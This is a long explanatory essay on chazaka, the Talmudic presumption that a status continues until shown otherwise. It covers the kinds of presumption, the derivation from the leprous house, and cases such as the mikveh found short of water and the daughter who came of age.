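# Chazaka: The Presumption That a Status Continues Until Shown Otherwise

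## What is chazaka, and which kinds are there?

In Jewish law, chazaka means a presumption, most often the presumption that a person or thing keeps its last known status until someone shows that it has changed. For example, people immerse in a ritual bath to remove ritual impurity, and the bath works only if it holds a minimum volume of water. Suppose the caretaker measured the bath last month and found it full, nobody has measured it since, and a man immerses today. Enough water may have leaked out to leave the bath below the minimum, but Jewish law still treats the bath as full and the man as pure. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *How Does Chazaka Operate?*, a lesson from an Israeli academy of Talmud study, uses much the same case. It adds that, on the usual understanding, chazaka permits people to go on assuming what they last knew but does not prove anything about the water.

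The man also has a last known status. He was impure this morning, so one could presume that he is impure still. Rabbi Michael Avraham answers this in *Lesson 32*, part of a series on the principles of Talmudic reasoning. He explains that the only reason to doubt the man's status is the doubt about the bath, so once the bath counts as full, no doubt about the man remains.

The bath's fullness is a bodily status, meaning a physical condition, while the man's impurity is a legal status, meaning his standing in law. Either may be presumed to continue, though several later jurists consider the presumption weaker for a legal status.

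### The kinds of chazaka

The word "chazaka" covers things that have little in common. Avraham notes that the standard Talmudic encyclopedia has fifteen long entries under that heading. Three kinds of presumption matter most.

The bath case uses the presumption of prior status. A presumption about conduct is based on how people usually behave. For instance, a court will assume that a borrower did not pay before the debt fell due, because people seldom pay early. A presumption by repetition is based on a run of similar events. An ox that has gored three times, for example, counts as dangerous, and its owner becomes liable for full damages. Greene (2026), a rabbi summarizing a list by the nineteenth-century authority Moses Sofer, gives the debtor and the ox as examples of two common kinds.

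These kinds of chazaka are easy to confuse. Rabbi Yechezkel Yakovson begins his lecture *Is Clarification Necessary in the Presence of a Rov or Chazaka?* by distinguishing status (a knife is fit for slaughter, a bath has enough water) from norms of behavior (such as how borrowers treat due dates). A presumption of prior status depends on someone having once observed the particular knife or bath, while a presumption about conduct needs no earlier observation of the individual and so applies even to a borrower the judge has never met. Repetition differs from both, because the three gorings give the ox a new status instead of preserving its old one.

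The difference matters when two witnesses testify to one version of events and two others testify to the opposite. *Halakhah and Phenomenology*, an essay on the Jewish thought blog Aspaqlaria, reports the view of *Shev Shema'tata*, a classic treatise on doubt by Aryeh Leib Heller (1745–1812). In that view, the court can still rely on the prior status of the person or thing in dispute, but not on a presumption about conduct. Even if one side's story fits normal human behavior much better, the court treats the case as evenly balanced. The essay explains that a presumption about conduct only indicates which possibility is likelier, and likelihood does not count once witnesses say they saw what happened, whereas prior status comes from an earlier observation that the conflicting testimony does not affect.

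Some presumptions are hard to classify. For example, judges presume that an ordinary person is fit to testify. Many authorities explain this as prior status, since the person began life without any disqualifying sin. Avraham reports that others think it is reasonable to assume an ordinary person is decent.

The word also has other meanings in property law. With money and movable goods, it can mean mere possession. Whoever holds the disputed item generally keeps it unless the other party brings proof, according to the entry *ḤAZAḲAH* in the Jewish Encyclopedia. With land and houses, it can mean three years of undisturbed use, after which an occupant who says he bought the property need not produce a deed. The Babylonian rabbi Rava gives the reason in Sefaria's *Bava Batra.29a*: buyers look after their deeds for about three years and then grow careless. When jurists use the word alone in discussions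 of doubt, they usually mean the presumption of prior status.

### Where the cases come from

Jewish law, or halakha, begins with the Torah, the Five Books of Moses. Around the year 200, rabbis in Roman Palestine compiled the Mishnah, a collection of short rulings arranged by subject. The Talmud records later rabbis' debates over the Mishnah. Of its two versions, the Babylonian, largely complete by about 600, has more authority. Citations to it give the tractate, leaf and side, so "Chullin 10b" means the second side of leaf 10 in Chullin, the tractate on slaughtering animals for food.

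The central text on chazaka is on leaf 10 of the Talmud's tractate Chullin. The rabbis there ask what entitles them to "establish the status of the matter on the basis of its presumptive status" (the translation in Hadran's *Chullin 10*), and one of them bases his answer on the biblical law of a house with a leprous mark.

The Talmud seldom gives a theory of its rules. It decides cases, compares them and raises objections, and the theories come mostly from readers who tried to reconcile all the decisions. The medieval authorities (Rishonim, from about 1000 to 1500) include Rashi, the standard commentator on the Talmud; the Tosafists, who wrote critical notes on the text and on Rashi; and Maimonides, who organized the whole law into a code. The later authorities (Acharonim) include Heller and, in the early twentieth century, Shimon Shkop. When these writers disagree, they very often accept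 the same ruling and dispute why it is correct.

### Purity and food

Many of the leading cases concern purity and impurity, which are ritual states that do not depend on physical cleanliness. They determine who may enter the Temple and who may touch or eat consecrated food. Maimonides writes, in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Immersion Pools.11*, that impurity "is not mud or filth that can be washed away with water", and that purity and impurity are decrees of Scripture that human understanding could not have worked out. Impurity spreads by contact, so a mistake about one person's status can affect everything that person handled afterwards.

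The remedy for most impurity is immersion in a ritual bath, or mikveh. The bath must hold at least 40 se'ah, an ancient measure; 40 se'ah is several hundred liters. If the bath is even one se'ah short, the immersion has no effect. Nobody can tell by looking whether a pool holds 40 se'ah or 39, so a bath can fall below the minimum unnoticed, which is the kind of hidden change that chazaka is meant to address.

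Terumah is the share of a crop that farmers set aside for the priests. Priests and their households must eat it in a state of purity, and the food itself can become impure. Maimonides gives the example of a loaf of terumah that falls into water used for a first washing of the hands. No one may eat impure terumah, and it should be burned, but pure terumah must not be burned. When it is unclear whether terumah is pure, either eating it or burning it therefore risks breaking a rule.

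In food law, slaughter is the main event that changes the presumption. The slaughterer cuts the animal's windpipe and gullet with a knife that must have no nick in its edge. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, Rav Huna, a Babylonian rabbi of the third century, ruled that meat is presumed forbidden, as it was while the animal lived, until someone establishes that the slaughter was proper. After that, the meat is presumed permitted until someone shows how it became forbidden. The butcher therefore need not search the carcass, except for organs such as the lungs that readily become diseased.

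Even properly slaughtered meat is forbidden if the animal was a tereifa, meaning that it had a grave physical defect. A hole through the stomach wall, for instance, makes an animal a tereifa because the wound would eventually have killed it. Butchers usually discover such defects only when they open the body after slaughter, and by then people may have been drinking the animal's milk for months.

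### What happens without a presumption

A doubt, in Hebrew safek, is a case in which the facts or the law are unknown and somebody still needs a ruling. Ordinarily, one must be strict if the doubt concerns a law of the Torah but may be lenient if it concerns a law that the rabbis added. For example, someone unsure whether a piece of meat comes from a tereifa, which the Torah forbids, should not eat it.

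However, this rule applies only when nothing else can settle the doubt. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Safek Sefeika (I)* explains that one relies first on witnesses and, if there are none, on majorities, last known states, assumed patterns of behavior and physical proximity. If all of these are missing, one is strict about Torah law and lenient about rabbinic law. Even then, the strict rule does not apply to a double doubt. If a piece of meat that may be forbidden gets lost in a vat of permitted food, a diner would break the law only if the piece was forbidden and was also the one on the fork, so the law permits the food.

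Majority, or rov, is the rule that a doubtful case follows most cases of its kind. For example, the Talmud, in the translation on Sefaria, permits meat found in the street near ten shops if nine of them sell permitted meat. The rule also covers majorities that nobody can count, such as the majority of animals that are not tereifa.

Chazaka can decide whether meat is permitted. A slaughterer ought to check his knife before each animal. Suppose he forgets, slaughters an animal, and then loses the knife, so nobody can check it. The prohibition on badly slaughtered meat comes from the Torah, so the ordinary rule of doubt would forbid the meat. But the knife was smooth at its last inspection. Aspaqlaria explains that it is presumed to have stayed smooth, so people may eat the meat.

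Chazaka matters most in cases like this, where it replaces a strict answer with a lenient one. Avraham cites a remark by Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish authority, that only the lenient rulings need a special source, because when the presumption points toward strictness, the ordinary rule would have required strictness anyway.

### Presumption, burden of proof and evidence

In a dispute over money, the ordinary rule of doubt gives little guidance, because whatever is strict for one party is lenient for the other. The court instead asks who must prove the case, and this is generally the claimant. The Babylonian rabbi Rav Ashi thought this too obvious to need a biblical verse, since it is the person in pain who goes to the physician. The rule settles who loses if there is no proof, but Avraham points out that it doesn't show who really owns the money.

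A burden of proof therefore differs from a presumption, which supplies a starting assumption, and from evidence, which bears on what happened. A case in tractate Ketubot of the *Babylonian Talmud* involves all three. Two men agree to swap a cow for an ass. Under Talmudic law a person can acquire an animal by pulling it. In a swap, once one man has pulled his new animal, the other man bears the risk for the animal he is due to receive, wherever it is. The owner of the ass pulls the cow. Before the owner of the cow can pull the ass, it is found dead, and nobody knows when it died. If it was alive when the cow changed hands, the cow's former owner bears the loss. If it was already dead, there was no swap and he gets the cow back.

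The ass was last seen alive, so the presumption of prior status treats it as alive at the moment of the exchange, which favors its former owner. Yet Rav Judah reported, in the name of his teacher Samuel, that this same man must prove that the ass was alive. The rabbis found the ruling hard to defend because it made him prove what was already presumed in his favor, just to keep a cow he already had the right to hold. Judah's brother Rami then told them to ignore the report. According to Rami, Samuel had actually said that proof must come from the person in whose domain the doubt first arose. That person is the cow's former owner, since the ass was already at his risk when the doubt arose. The two versions of Samuel's ruling place the burden on opposite parties, though the ass is presumed alive in both.

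A presumption gives way entirely once evidence refutes it. If a neighbor testified to seeing the carcass at dawn, hours before the exchange, the cow's former owner would win, whatever the presumption was and whoever had the burden of proof.

Evidence can also come from a physical sign instead of witnesses. The same leaf of the Talmud describes a butcher who finds a needle through the stomach wall of an animal he has slaughtered, which makes the animal a tereifa and its meat worthless to him. If a crust has formed over the wound, the injury happened at least three days before the slaughter, and a butcher who bought the animal within those three days can demand his money back. If there is no crust, the wound could date from before or after the sale, and the claimant must bring proof. Who counts as the claimant depends on whether the butcher has already paid.

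## Where does the rule come from, and why follow it?

The rabbis of the Talmud traced the presumption of prior status to a verse about a leprous house, and medieval commentators found a reason for it in the Mishnah. Both are open to dispute, because one Talmudic rabbi rejected the proof from the verse and the Mishnah gives its reason in only a few words.

### The leprous house

Leviticus 14 describes a kind of leprosy that appears as greenish or reddish depressions in the walls of a house. The owner reports it to a priest, who has the house emptied so that its contents will not become impure with it. The priest then goes in to look. If the mark is suspicious, he goes out to the entrance and quarantines the house for seven days.

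A mark below a minimum size does not count. The third-century rabbi Yonatan, whose argument appears in Hadran's text of Chullin 10b, noticed that the priest sees the mark while he is inside the house but imposes the quarantine only after he has left. The mark might have shrunk below the minimum in between, which would void the quarantine, yet the Torah does not require him to go back and check. Yonatan concluded that the law treats the mark as still being the size it was when the priest saw it.

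Rav Acha bar Yaakov objected that the priest might walk out backward. He would then see the mark the whole way, so nobody would need to presume anything.

Abaye gave two answers. He said that walking out backward is not what the Torah means by going out. He also said that if the mark is on the wall behind the door, the priest will lose sight of it whichever way he faces. The priest may not open a window to see it, because the Mishnah forbids opening windows in a dark house to inspect a mark.

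Rava accepted neither answer. On the Day of Atonement the High Priest leaves the innermost room of the Temple walking backward, facing the Ark, and the Torah still describes him as going out. Rava also thought that the ban on opening windows applied only before a mark had been established. Once the priest has seen one, he may open a window to view it.

Rava's replies save Rav Acha's objection, but the passage then cites a baraita, a teaching from the period of the Mishnah that its compilers left out. It says the priest should quarantine the house while standing outside, beside the doorway, not from his own home or under the lintel. But if he does go home first, the quarantine is still valid. He cannot see the mark from his own house, so the quarantine seems to depend on presuming that the mark has not changed. Rav Acha had an answer to this too, given at the top of leaf 11 on Sefaria: perhaps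 a row of men stands between the two houses, each telling the next that the mark is still there.

Nobody in the Talmud refutes the row of men, and the discussion moves on to majority. It is hard to believe that priests worked this way, but Rav Acha's objection doesn't depend on it. Yonatan's proof requires a case in which the quarantine is valid although nobody is watching the mark, and Rav Acha could always add a watcher. (Even his row of men leaves a small gap, since the mark could shrink while the message was on its way.) But the Torah mentions no watchers, which counts against him. The Jewish Encyclopedia argues roughly that Scripture does not mention the chance that the mark shrank, so it must presume that the mark stayed as it was. This is an argument from silence, and its strength depends on how much detail one expects from a short biblical law.

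### What did Rav Acha reject?

Medieval authorities disagreed about what Rav Acha was rejecting. Avraham reports that Rashi and Rabbenu Gershom thought he rejected the presumption itself. Nahmanides and two later Spanish authorities, Rashba and Ran, thought he accepted the presumption and rejected only this proof of it.

If they are right, Rav Acha must have had some other basis for the rule. Samuel Edels, a Polish commentator of about 1600, suggested an oral tradition from Moses at Sinai. Avraham finds this forced, since Rav Acha mentions no such tradition, and proposes that Rav Acha thought the rule too reasonable to need a source.

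Nahmanides's view that only lenient rulings need a source makes the verse harder to use, because the presumption leads to a strict result in the leprous house case, where the house is quarantined. Avraham suggests that the case may still resemble a lenient one. A premise of the Talmud's argument is that the house would have escaped quarantine without the presumption, perhaps because doubts about impurity follow special rules. The presumption therefore changes the outcome, as it does when it permits doubtful meat.

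The verse is also narrower than the rule. It concerns the size of a mark, which is a physical status, and some later authorities held that it cannot show that a legal status continues too, because the presumption about legal status is weaker. Shimon Shkop agreed that it is weaker but thought the verse could support both. He reasoned that once the Torah has allowed a presumption to remove a doubt, there is no reason to limit it to physical facts.

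### The argument from reason

The Mishnah's reason appears in a ruling about nazirites (Nazir 9:2). A nazirite vows to avoid wine, haircuts and contact with the dead for a set period, and shaves his head at the end. If he then learns that he had been impure from a corpse, he loses the days he counted, unless it was "impurity of the deep", meaning that nobody had known about the corpse.

The Mishnah's example is a man who bathes in a cave where someone later finds a corpse. If the corpse was floating at the mouth of the cave, he is impure. If it was embedded in the floor, he keeps the status he had before he went in. A man who was pure and only wanted to cool off remains pure, while a man who went in to purify himself from corpse impurity remains impure. The Mishnah's reason is that "there are grounds for the matter".

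Commentators have read these last words differently. Ovadiah of Bartenura, a fifteenth-century commentator, took them to explain only why the exception for hidden corpses is limited to people who were pure to begin with. *Tosafot Yom Tov*, a seventeenth-century commentary, objects that on this reading the words add nothing to what the Mishnah has already said.

Maimonides thought they gave the reason for the presumption itself. He held that once people have established how something stands, they should assume it stays that way until something clearly changes it, because if they followed mere possibilities there would be no end to the matter. *Tosafot Yom Tov* adds that if mere possibilities counted, nobody could ever establish anything, since anyone who says "perhaps it changed" can equally say "perhaps it did not". The commentary plays on the Hebrew idiom for "grounds", which literally means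 "feet", by saying that a mere possibility never stands still, as though it had feet and kept walking.

This is convincing when nothing has happened to raise a doubt. People treat a man as the son of his reputed father, and a congregation assumes that a boy it calls to the Torah is old enough if everyone believes he is. If the mere possibility of error could suspend such assumptions, people could hardly do anything.

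But Avraham points out that there is good reason to doubt the purity of the man in the cave, because someone found a corpse there. A court could settle the case by following the ordinary rule of doubt, being strict, and declaring him impure. The threat of endless possibilities therefore does not explain why the court should prefer the presumption.

Avraham's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of rationale. A factual rationale shows that a rule helps to find out what happened. For example, a court has reason to believe a litigant who could have told a better lie, because a liar would probably have told it. A legal rationale shows that a rule is a sensible way to decide a case even though it doesn't help to establish the facts. Avraham's example is the rule that the claimant bears the burden of proof. In Bava Kamma 46b, Rav Ashi thought this rule too obvious to need a verse.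 If he was right, logic alone can justify a rule that doesn't help to establish the facts.

In the same way, Avraham argues, a change of status needs a reason, whereas its continuance does not. Until someone shows that the bather became impure, the law has no ground for moving him out of the class of pure people, even if the chances are exactly even. This settles his legal position, so no doubt remains for the strict rule to govern. (Whether the presumption also establishes any fact is a further dispute.)

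This answers the objection, but it differs slightly from Maimonides' own argument. Maimonides warned that possibilities never end, while Avraham defends a default for cases where the doubt is real and limited. Avraham presents his argument as a reconstruction, since he thinks Maimonides must have had a rationale like it in mind.

The comparison with a lawsuit is also imperfect. A claimant asks the court to take something from another person, so it seems fair that he should have to justify this. Nobody in the cave is making a claim. Someone might agree that changes need reasons, but think it much worse to treat an impure man as pure than the reverse. He could then say that a corpse under the water is reason enough. Avraham's principle therefore needs a judgment about which mistakes matter more, and the idea of continuity does not provide one.

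It is also uncertain whether the Mishnah's phrase was meant to state a general principle. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal (2020) notes in *The Birth of Doubt* that the phrase recurs later in the chapter. He observes that some of those cases do not depend on prior status, and that in some the phrase seems to be a claim about what is likely. Avraham, by contrast, counts the next two paragraphs of the Mishnah as further examples of the presumption.

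Whether the rule comes from a verse or from reason affects how widely it applies. Jurists apply a rule that rests only on a biblical decree as narrowly as they can, but they extend a rule based on reason as far as the reason goes. Suppose an animal may not have been slaughtered properly. While it was alive, its meat was forbidden because the Torah bans eating flesh from a living creature. Now that it is dead, its meat may be forbidden under a different prohibition, the one against meat from a badly slaughtered animal. Rashi and the Tosafists disagreed about whether the old forbidden status carries over. Avraham's account gives good reason to say that it does not. The original ban has ended, so something has changed whichever way the court rules, and a preference for leaving things alone no longer supports either ruling. The court can then apply the ordinary rule of doubt.

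### How the early rabbis came to make rules for doubt

The presumption was in use before Yonatan derived it from the leprous house. In one example from the Mishnah, someone slaughters a gravely ill animal. The meat is permitted only if the animal gave some sign of life, such as a twitching leg, since otherwise it may have died before the knife reached it. If the animal was known to be healthy, no sign is needed, because the rabbis relied on its earlier health to presume it was still alive. The Jewish Encyclopedia therefore treats the derivation from Leviticus as an example of the Talmud's general habit of seeking a biblical basis for every principle. This early use is also consistent with the view of Edels, who thought the rule was as old as Moses.

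Halbertal argues that systematic rules for doubt first appear in the Mishnah and in the Tosefta, a companion collection, whose oldest traditions go back to the first century BCE. Except for a few in the Bible, he finds no directives about uncertain cases in other Jewish legal writings of that period or earlier, including the Dead Sea Scrolls and the works of Philo and Josephus. Each of the biblical directives covers one narrow situation, such as the procedure for a corpse found in open country. Biblical characters often settle doubts by asking God directly or consulting an oracle. Halbertal cites the scholar Chaya Halberstam, who argues that the change came because judges could no longer expect God to decide and had to take responsibility for judging without certainty.

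Berman (2021), in *How to Live Communally Amidst Doubts*, thinks Halbertal makes the break with the Bible too sharp. He points to the ordeal of the wife suspected of adultery, which explicitly deals with a legal doubt. Halbertal lists this passage himself, but says it leaves the decision to God. The two differ mainly over whether such cases count as precedents for the later rules.

To explain why the rabbis wanted such rules, Halbertal starts with the Dead Sea sect, which apparently had none. Its members ate together and may have refused all food prepared by outsiders. If so, they would seldom have had to ask where a piece of meat came from. Halbertal concedes that this is conjecture, since the sect's writings omit the subject without explanation.

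The rabbis, by contrast, legislated for people who shopped in markets, where buyers could not trace produce that came through middlemen. Farmers owed about a fifth of their crop in priestly gifts and tithes, and many did not give the full amount. If every buyer had had to make up the whole amount, careful Jews would have traded only with one another. The rabbis instead required a buyer of doubtful produce to set aside only 1 percent for a priest, along with a second tithe that the owner could eat in Jerusalem. Halbertal thinks the rules of doubt in general, including the presumption of prior status, were meant to let observant people live among others whose conduct they could not check.

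Berman largely agrees, but adds that hunger may explain some of the leniency about food. Jews in late antiquity could not rely on having enough to eat, so throwing away doubtful meat was a greater hardship for them than it would be for most people today.

Halbertal also sees the rules as evidence of which mistakes the rabbis feared most. If a wall collapsed on the Sabbath, they let people clear the rubble even when nobody knew whether anyone was under it, or whether anyone trapped there was still alive. They preferred a needless breach of the Sabbath to a preventable death. They were much less afraid of someone unknowingly eating forbidden meat, which suggests to Halbertal that they did not think of such meat as a kind of spiritual poison.

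Some pious Jews were more afraid of sin. The Mishnah describes Bava ben Buta, who lived while the Temple stood and brought an offering every day for sins he might have committed without knowing it. The only exception was the day after the Day of Atonement, when he was told to wait until he had an actual doubt. Most of the rabbis held that such an offering required a particular event rather than a general worry about having sinned, as when a man eats one of two pieces of fat and then learns that one of them was forbidden. Halbertal doubts that people like Bava ben Buta would have relied on a presumption of prior status.

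In a dispute in the Tosefta, the rabbis resist this kind of worry with the argument that Maimonides later made. The dispute concerns the red heifer, a cow whose ashes purify people who have had contact with the dead. The heifer becomes unfit if anyone puts it to work, so Rabbi Yehudah wanted people to guard it. His colleagues replied that "there is no end to this" and that the animal keeps its presumption of fitness. Nobody had seen the heifer working, and there was no sign that it had. Halbertal stresses that the presumption here prevents a doubt from arising rather than resolving one. Used this way, the argument from endless possibilities avoids Avraham's objection, which applies only once there is something definite to doubt.

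## When a change is discovered, from what moment does it count?

In the dispute over the red heifer, nobody had noticed any change. The problem is harder when people discover a change but cannot tell when it happened. A man's relatives may learn that he has died but not when, or a driver may find that his car has been stolen without knowing when it was taken. In Jewish law, the leading case of this kind is a ritual bath that is found to have too little water.

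### The bath that ran short

A caretaker measures a ritual bath and finds at least 40 se'ah of water in it. Some weeks later he measures it again and finds less. In the meantime, people have immersed there and then handled food that must stay pure. Under the Mishnah's ruling (Mikvaot 2:2, in the translation on Sefaria), all of that food is impure. The ruling applies back to the last time anyone knew the bath was full. According to Dafyomi.co.il's *Tevilah in a Safek Mikveh*, Rabbi Elazar ben Pedat ruled out a more lenient reading, under which it would apply back only 24 hours.

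One might have expected the opposite, because the bath's last known status favors the bathers. Their own last known status, however, counts against them.

Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Samekh Vav, Part 3* describes how two early rabbis, Tarfon and Akiva, argued over this conflict when a ritual bath at Yavneh turned out to be short of water. Tarfon said that the bath was presumed full, and that a doubt was not enough reason to declare it short. Akiva said that the man who had immersed in it was presumed impure, and that he should not be declared pure because of a doubt. Since the two arguments had the same form, both men looked for a precedent in the Temple.

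Tarfon compared the bath to a priest who turns out to be the son of a divorced woman. Priests may not marry divorced women, and the son of such a marriage is unfit to serve, but the sacrifices he has already offered remain valid. Akiva compared it to a priest who turns out to have a physical blemish, whose past sacrifices are invalid. He thought his comparison was closer because a shortage, like a blemish, is a defect in the thing itself, whereas the divorced woman's son is unfit because of his mother. He also argued that one witness is enough to establish a shortage or a blemish, while disqualifying the son takes two, and Tarfon conceded.

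Akiva won by precedent, but the precedent does not explain why the bather's status should outweigh the bath's. The rabbis give a reason in a passage of tractate Niddah, translated in Hadran's *Niddah 2*. They say that the bath's present shortage and the bather's earlier impurity both weigh against purity. The shortage weakens the presumption that the bath was full on the day of the immersion, though it does not prove that the bath was short then. Before the second measurement, that presumption was strong enough to settle the bather's status. Now it is not, so his earlier impurity counts against him.

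A person whose impurity is in doubt usually counts as impure in a private place and pure in a public one. The Sages, meaning the majority in the Mishnah, ruled the bathers impure in both, so they must have regarded the impurity as certain. Priests therefore have to burn any terumah that the bathers touched. If the impurity were only doubtful, the terumah would be "suspended", meaning that nobody could eat or burn it.

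Rabbi Shimon thought it was only doubtful. He ruled that the bathers are pure if the bath was in a public place, and that the terumah is suspended if the bath was in a private one. The Talmud quotes this dissent, but it is missing from the text of the Mishnah.

In Hadran's *Niddah 3*, the rabbis suggest that both sides modeled their positions on the biblical law of the suspected wife. If a husband warns his wife about a particular man and she then secludes herself with him, she is forbidden to her husband until she undergoes an ordeal, just as if the adultery were certain. The Sages treated the doubtful bath in the same way. Rabbi Shimon replied that the warning and the seclusion give "grounds for the matter" in the wife's case, but nothing comparable suggests that the bath was already short of water earlier. The same phrase appears in the Mishnah about the nazirite, and here it plainly refers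 to evidence.

The same passage offers another basis for Rabbi Shimon's view. If a pure man may have touched something impure in a public place, he stays pure, and Rabbi Shimon may have applied the same leniency to a man who may have failed to purify himself. The Sages answered that the first man started out pure, while the bather started out impure. This is a good reason not to declare the bather pure, but it does not explain why they were certain that he was impure.

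Their ruling covers severe impurity, such as impurity from a corpse, but makes an exception for lesser kinds, such as that of a man who ate impure food. If he immerses in a bath that may not have held enough water, he is pure. Schiffman (1998), in *Mishnah Miqva’ot 2:2-4, 8:1*, notes that the rabbis themselves had decreed these lesser impurities. Rabbi Yose rejected the exception because he held that anything presumed impure stays so until someone knows that it has become pure.

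Under this exception, two men could immerse in the same bath within the same minute, one with a severe impurity and one with a lesser one, and only the second would count as pure. Since the water was the same for both, the rulings cannot simply be estimates of when the bath ran short.

### An illustration with dates

Suppose the bath held at least 40 se'ah on day 0 and less than that on day 30, and a man with a severe impurity immersed on day 10. Assume, for illustration, that the bath was equally likely to fall below 40 se'ah on any of the 30 days. The chance that it was already short on day 10 is 10 in 30, or one third. The man is twice as likely to be pure as impure, but the Sages rule that he is impure.

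They would rule the same way if he had immersed on day 1, when the chance of a shortage was one in thirty, or on day 29, when it was twenty-nine in thirty, so the ruling does not depend on the odds. The man's earlier impurity does not change those odds, because his condition when he arrived has no bearing on whether the bath was leaking. Only the shortage is evidence about the water, so the two factors do not add up as two pieces of evidence would. The impurity sets the legal default once the bath's status is in question.

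A one-third chance that the man defiled the terumah he touched is a good reason not to eat it, but a poor reason to burn it. Burning pure terumah is also forbidden, and on these numbers the priests would be burning pure food two times out of three. If the Sages were only being cautious, Rabbi Shimon's rule for a private place would make more sense, because suspending the terumah avoids both eating impure food and burning pure food.

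The illustration depends heavily on the assumption that every day is equally likely, which does not hold for a bath with a steady leak. If the bath held 41 se'ah on day 0 and 35 on day 30, it lost a fifth of a se'ah a day and fell below the minimum after day 5, so the man immersed too late. If it began with 45 se'ah and ended with 35, it stayed above the minimum until day 15, and he immersed in time. A caretaker who kept records and knew that the leak was steady could work out the answer. The Mishnah's ruling is the same for a bath that is slightly short and one that is nearly empty.

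### Slow and sudden changes

The rabbis considered whether the speed of a change should matter when they compared the bath with a woman who notices menstrual blood, which makes her impure, after she has been handling pure food. Shammai ruled that she is impure only from the moment she notices it. Hillel ruled that any food she has handled since her last examination is affected, even if that examination was several days earlier. The Sages chose the time since her last examination or 24 hours, whichever is shorter. In the example Maimonides gives in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Those Who Defile Bed or Seat 3*, a woman finds no blood in the morning and finds some at noon, so whatever she touched in between is impure. If her last examination was two or three days before, only the final 24 hours count. But a woman with a fixed cycle is impure only from the time she sees blood.

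According to the Talmud's first explanation, Shammai relied on the woman's earlier status of purity. Hillel accepted the presumption in general but denied that it holds when the change comes from the thing's own nature. A woman's body bleeds at regular intervals, so he saw no reason to assume that it had stayed as it was. Yet even in Hillel's view, the terumah she touched is only suspended. The rabbis asked why the law is harsher about the bath.

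Their first answer was that water trickles away, so the bath may have fallen short long ago, whereas bleeding begins at a particular moment. They withdrew this answer because blood too may come little by little. Instead, they counted the factors pointing to impurity. There are two in the case of the bath, because the bath is short of water and the bather was impure. In the woman's case there is only the blood, because the food she touched started out pure, as Rashi points out in Steinsaltz Center's *Niddah Daf 2b*.

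The rabbis applied the idea of two factors broadly. If someone finds a dead creeping animal in an alley, everything that was in the alley since the last inspection or sweeping becomes impure, and even Shammai agreed. The rabbis explained that the carcass could have come from the alley itself or from elsewhere, and that this is like having two factors. These possibilities are two ways the animal could have been there earlier, rather than two prior statuses.

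Other explanations of Shammai's view do without prior status altogether. Perhaps a woman would have felt any earlier bleeding, or perhaps any earlier blood would have come out at once. When Hillel challenged him with the case of a basket in which someone finds a dead creeping animal after taking pure food out of it, Shammai agreed that the food is impure. He explained that a basket has a bottom, where a carcass can lie unnoticed. On this reading, he dated the bleeding by asking what people would have noticed. (Another tradition says he was afraid that couples would avoid marital relations if women had to worry about earlier bleeding.)

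The speed of a change also matters when wine sours. A man designates a barrel of wine as terumah for the wine in his other barrels. He drinks from the others and tastes the designated barrel from time to time, then finds that it has turned to vinegar, which cannot serve as terumah for wine. According to an early ruling in the Tosefta, the barrel certainly still held wine for the first three days after he last tasted it, so whatever he drank in those days was permitted. The status of anything he drank later is in doubt.

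Rashi reports that two rabbis disagreed about which three days the ruling means. Yochanan said the barrel certainly held wine for the three days after the last inspection. Joshua ben Levi said it certainly held vinegar for the three days before the discovery, because wine takes at least three days to sour completely. If the inspection was on day 0 and the discovery on day 30, Yochanan would be certain about the first three days and Joshua about the last three, and both would treat the days in between as doubtful.

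This seems inconsistent with the ruling about the bath. The barrel also has two factors against it, since it now holds vinegar and the other wine began without terumah set aside for it. By the Sages' reasoning, the man's wine should count as certainly unfit to drink. Rabbi Chanina of Sura answered that the ruling about the barrel comes from Rabbi Shimon, who treated the bath as doubtful too. The Sages would have been stricter about the wine.

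The Tosafists later revived the argument from speed to defend the proof from the leprous house. Nobody in that proof finds that the mark has shrunk, so the Tosafists asked how it could support a rule for cases where someone does find a change. They replied that the priest may return after a week and find the mark faded, and the law still treats anyone who entered during that week as impure.

But the mark is smaller now, and the visitor was pure when he went in, so by the reasoning applied to the bath, he would seem to be pure. The Tosafists answered that a bath usually loses water gradually, so it may well have been short for some time, whereas a leprous mark usually shrinks below the minimum all at once. They therefore presumed that the mark was still large enough when the priest walked out. After that its size does not matter, because under Scripture the house stays impure until the priest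 returns to inspect it.

So the speed of a change affects how far people can trust the earlier status. If something declines gradually, its present condition is a reason to doubt its condition last week, while a sudden change gives much less reason for doubt. But knowing whether a change was gradual or sudden doesn't establish its date unless someone also knows the rate, as Joshua ben Levi did with the vinegar.

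### The daughter who came of age

Some changes are due at a known time. In Talmudic law, a father could betroth his daughter until she reached full adulthood, normally about six months after the first stage of maturity, which began at around twelve. Hadran's *Kiddushin 79* gives the case of a father who, while traveling, accepts one man's betrothal for his daughter on the day the six months end. She accepts another man's in town the same day. An examination then shows that she is an adult.

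Rav, a leading Babylonian rabbi of the third century, held that since the daughter is an adult now, she was already an adult that morning, so her father's betrothal is void. Samuel thought she might have matured only during the day, so he treated both betrothals as possibly valid. She could not marry either man until the other divorced her. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *79a* describes Rav as extending her present status backward, while Samuel still gives weight to her earlier status.

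The case of the bath was a difficulty for Samuel's view, because the Sages do presume that the bath was already short of water earlier. The rabbis defended him by again counting factors. There are two in the case of the bath, but only the daughter's adulthood counts against her father's betrothal.

Samuel was annoyed when a judge followed Rav, and asked sarcastically whether this man had received a larger helping of wisdom than everyone else. But the Talmud's final ruling goes against Samuel.

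Rav's view is less sweeping than it looks. If the father had accepted the betrothal earlier in the six months, Rav would not have disregarded it. The rabbis also say in his defense that it makes little sense to presume a body kept its earlier status when it was due to mature. The Tosafists add that the physical signs of adulthood usually appear in the morning. If so, Rav had a factual reason for dating her adulthood as he did and did not need a general rule that present conditions are presumed to have existed earlier. Meir Halevi, a medieval Spanish authority, read Rav more narrowly still, as ruling this way only if the daughter herself says she was already an adult. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *79b* notes that the Shulchan Arukh, Joseph Karo's standard sixteenth-century code, quotes both readings.

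The rabbis compared this with a dispute about gifts. A man who gives away everything because he thinks he is dying can take it back if he recovers, but a man who was healthy when he made the gift cannot. Suppose a man says he was dying when he made the gift, and the recipients say he was healthy. Rabbi Natan ruled that if the man is healthy now, he must prove that he was ill then, and if he is ill now, the recipients must prove that he was healthy. This looks like Rav's approach of judging the past by the present. But Samuel could reply that people are generally healthy, so anyone who says he was an exception must prove it.

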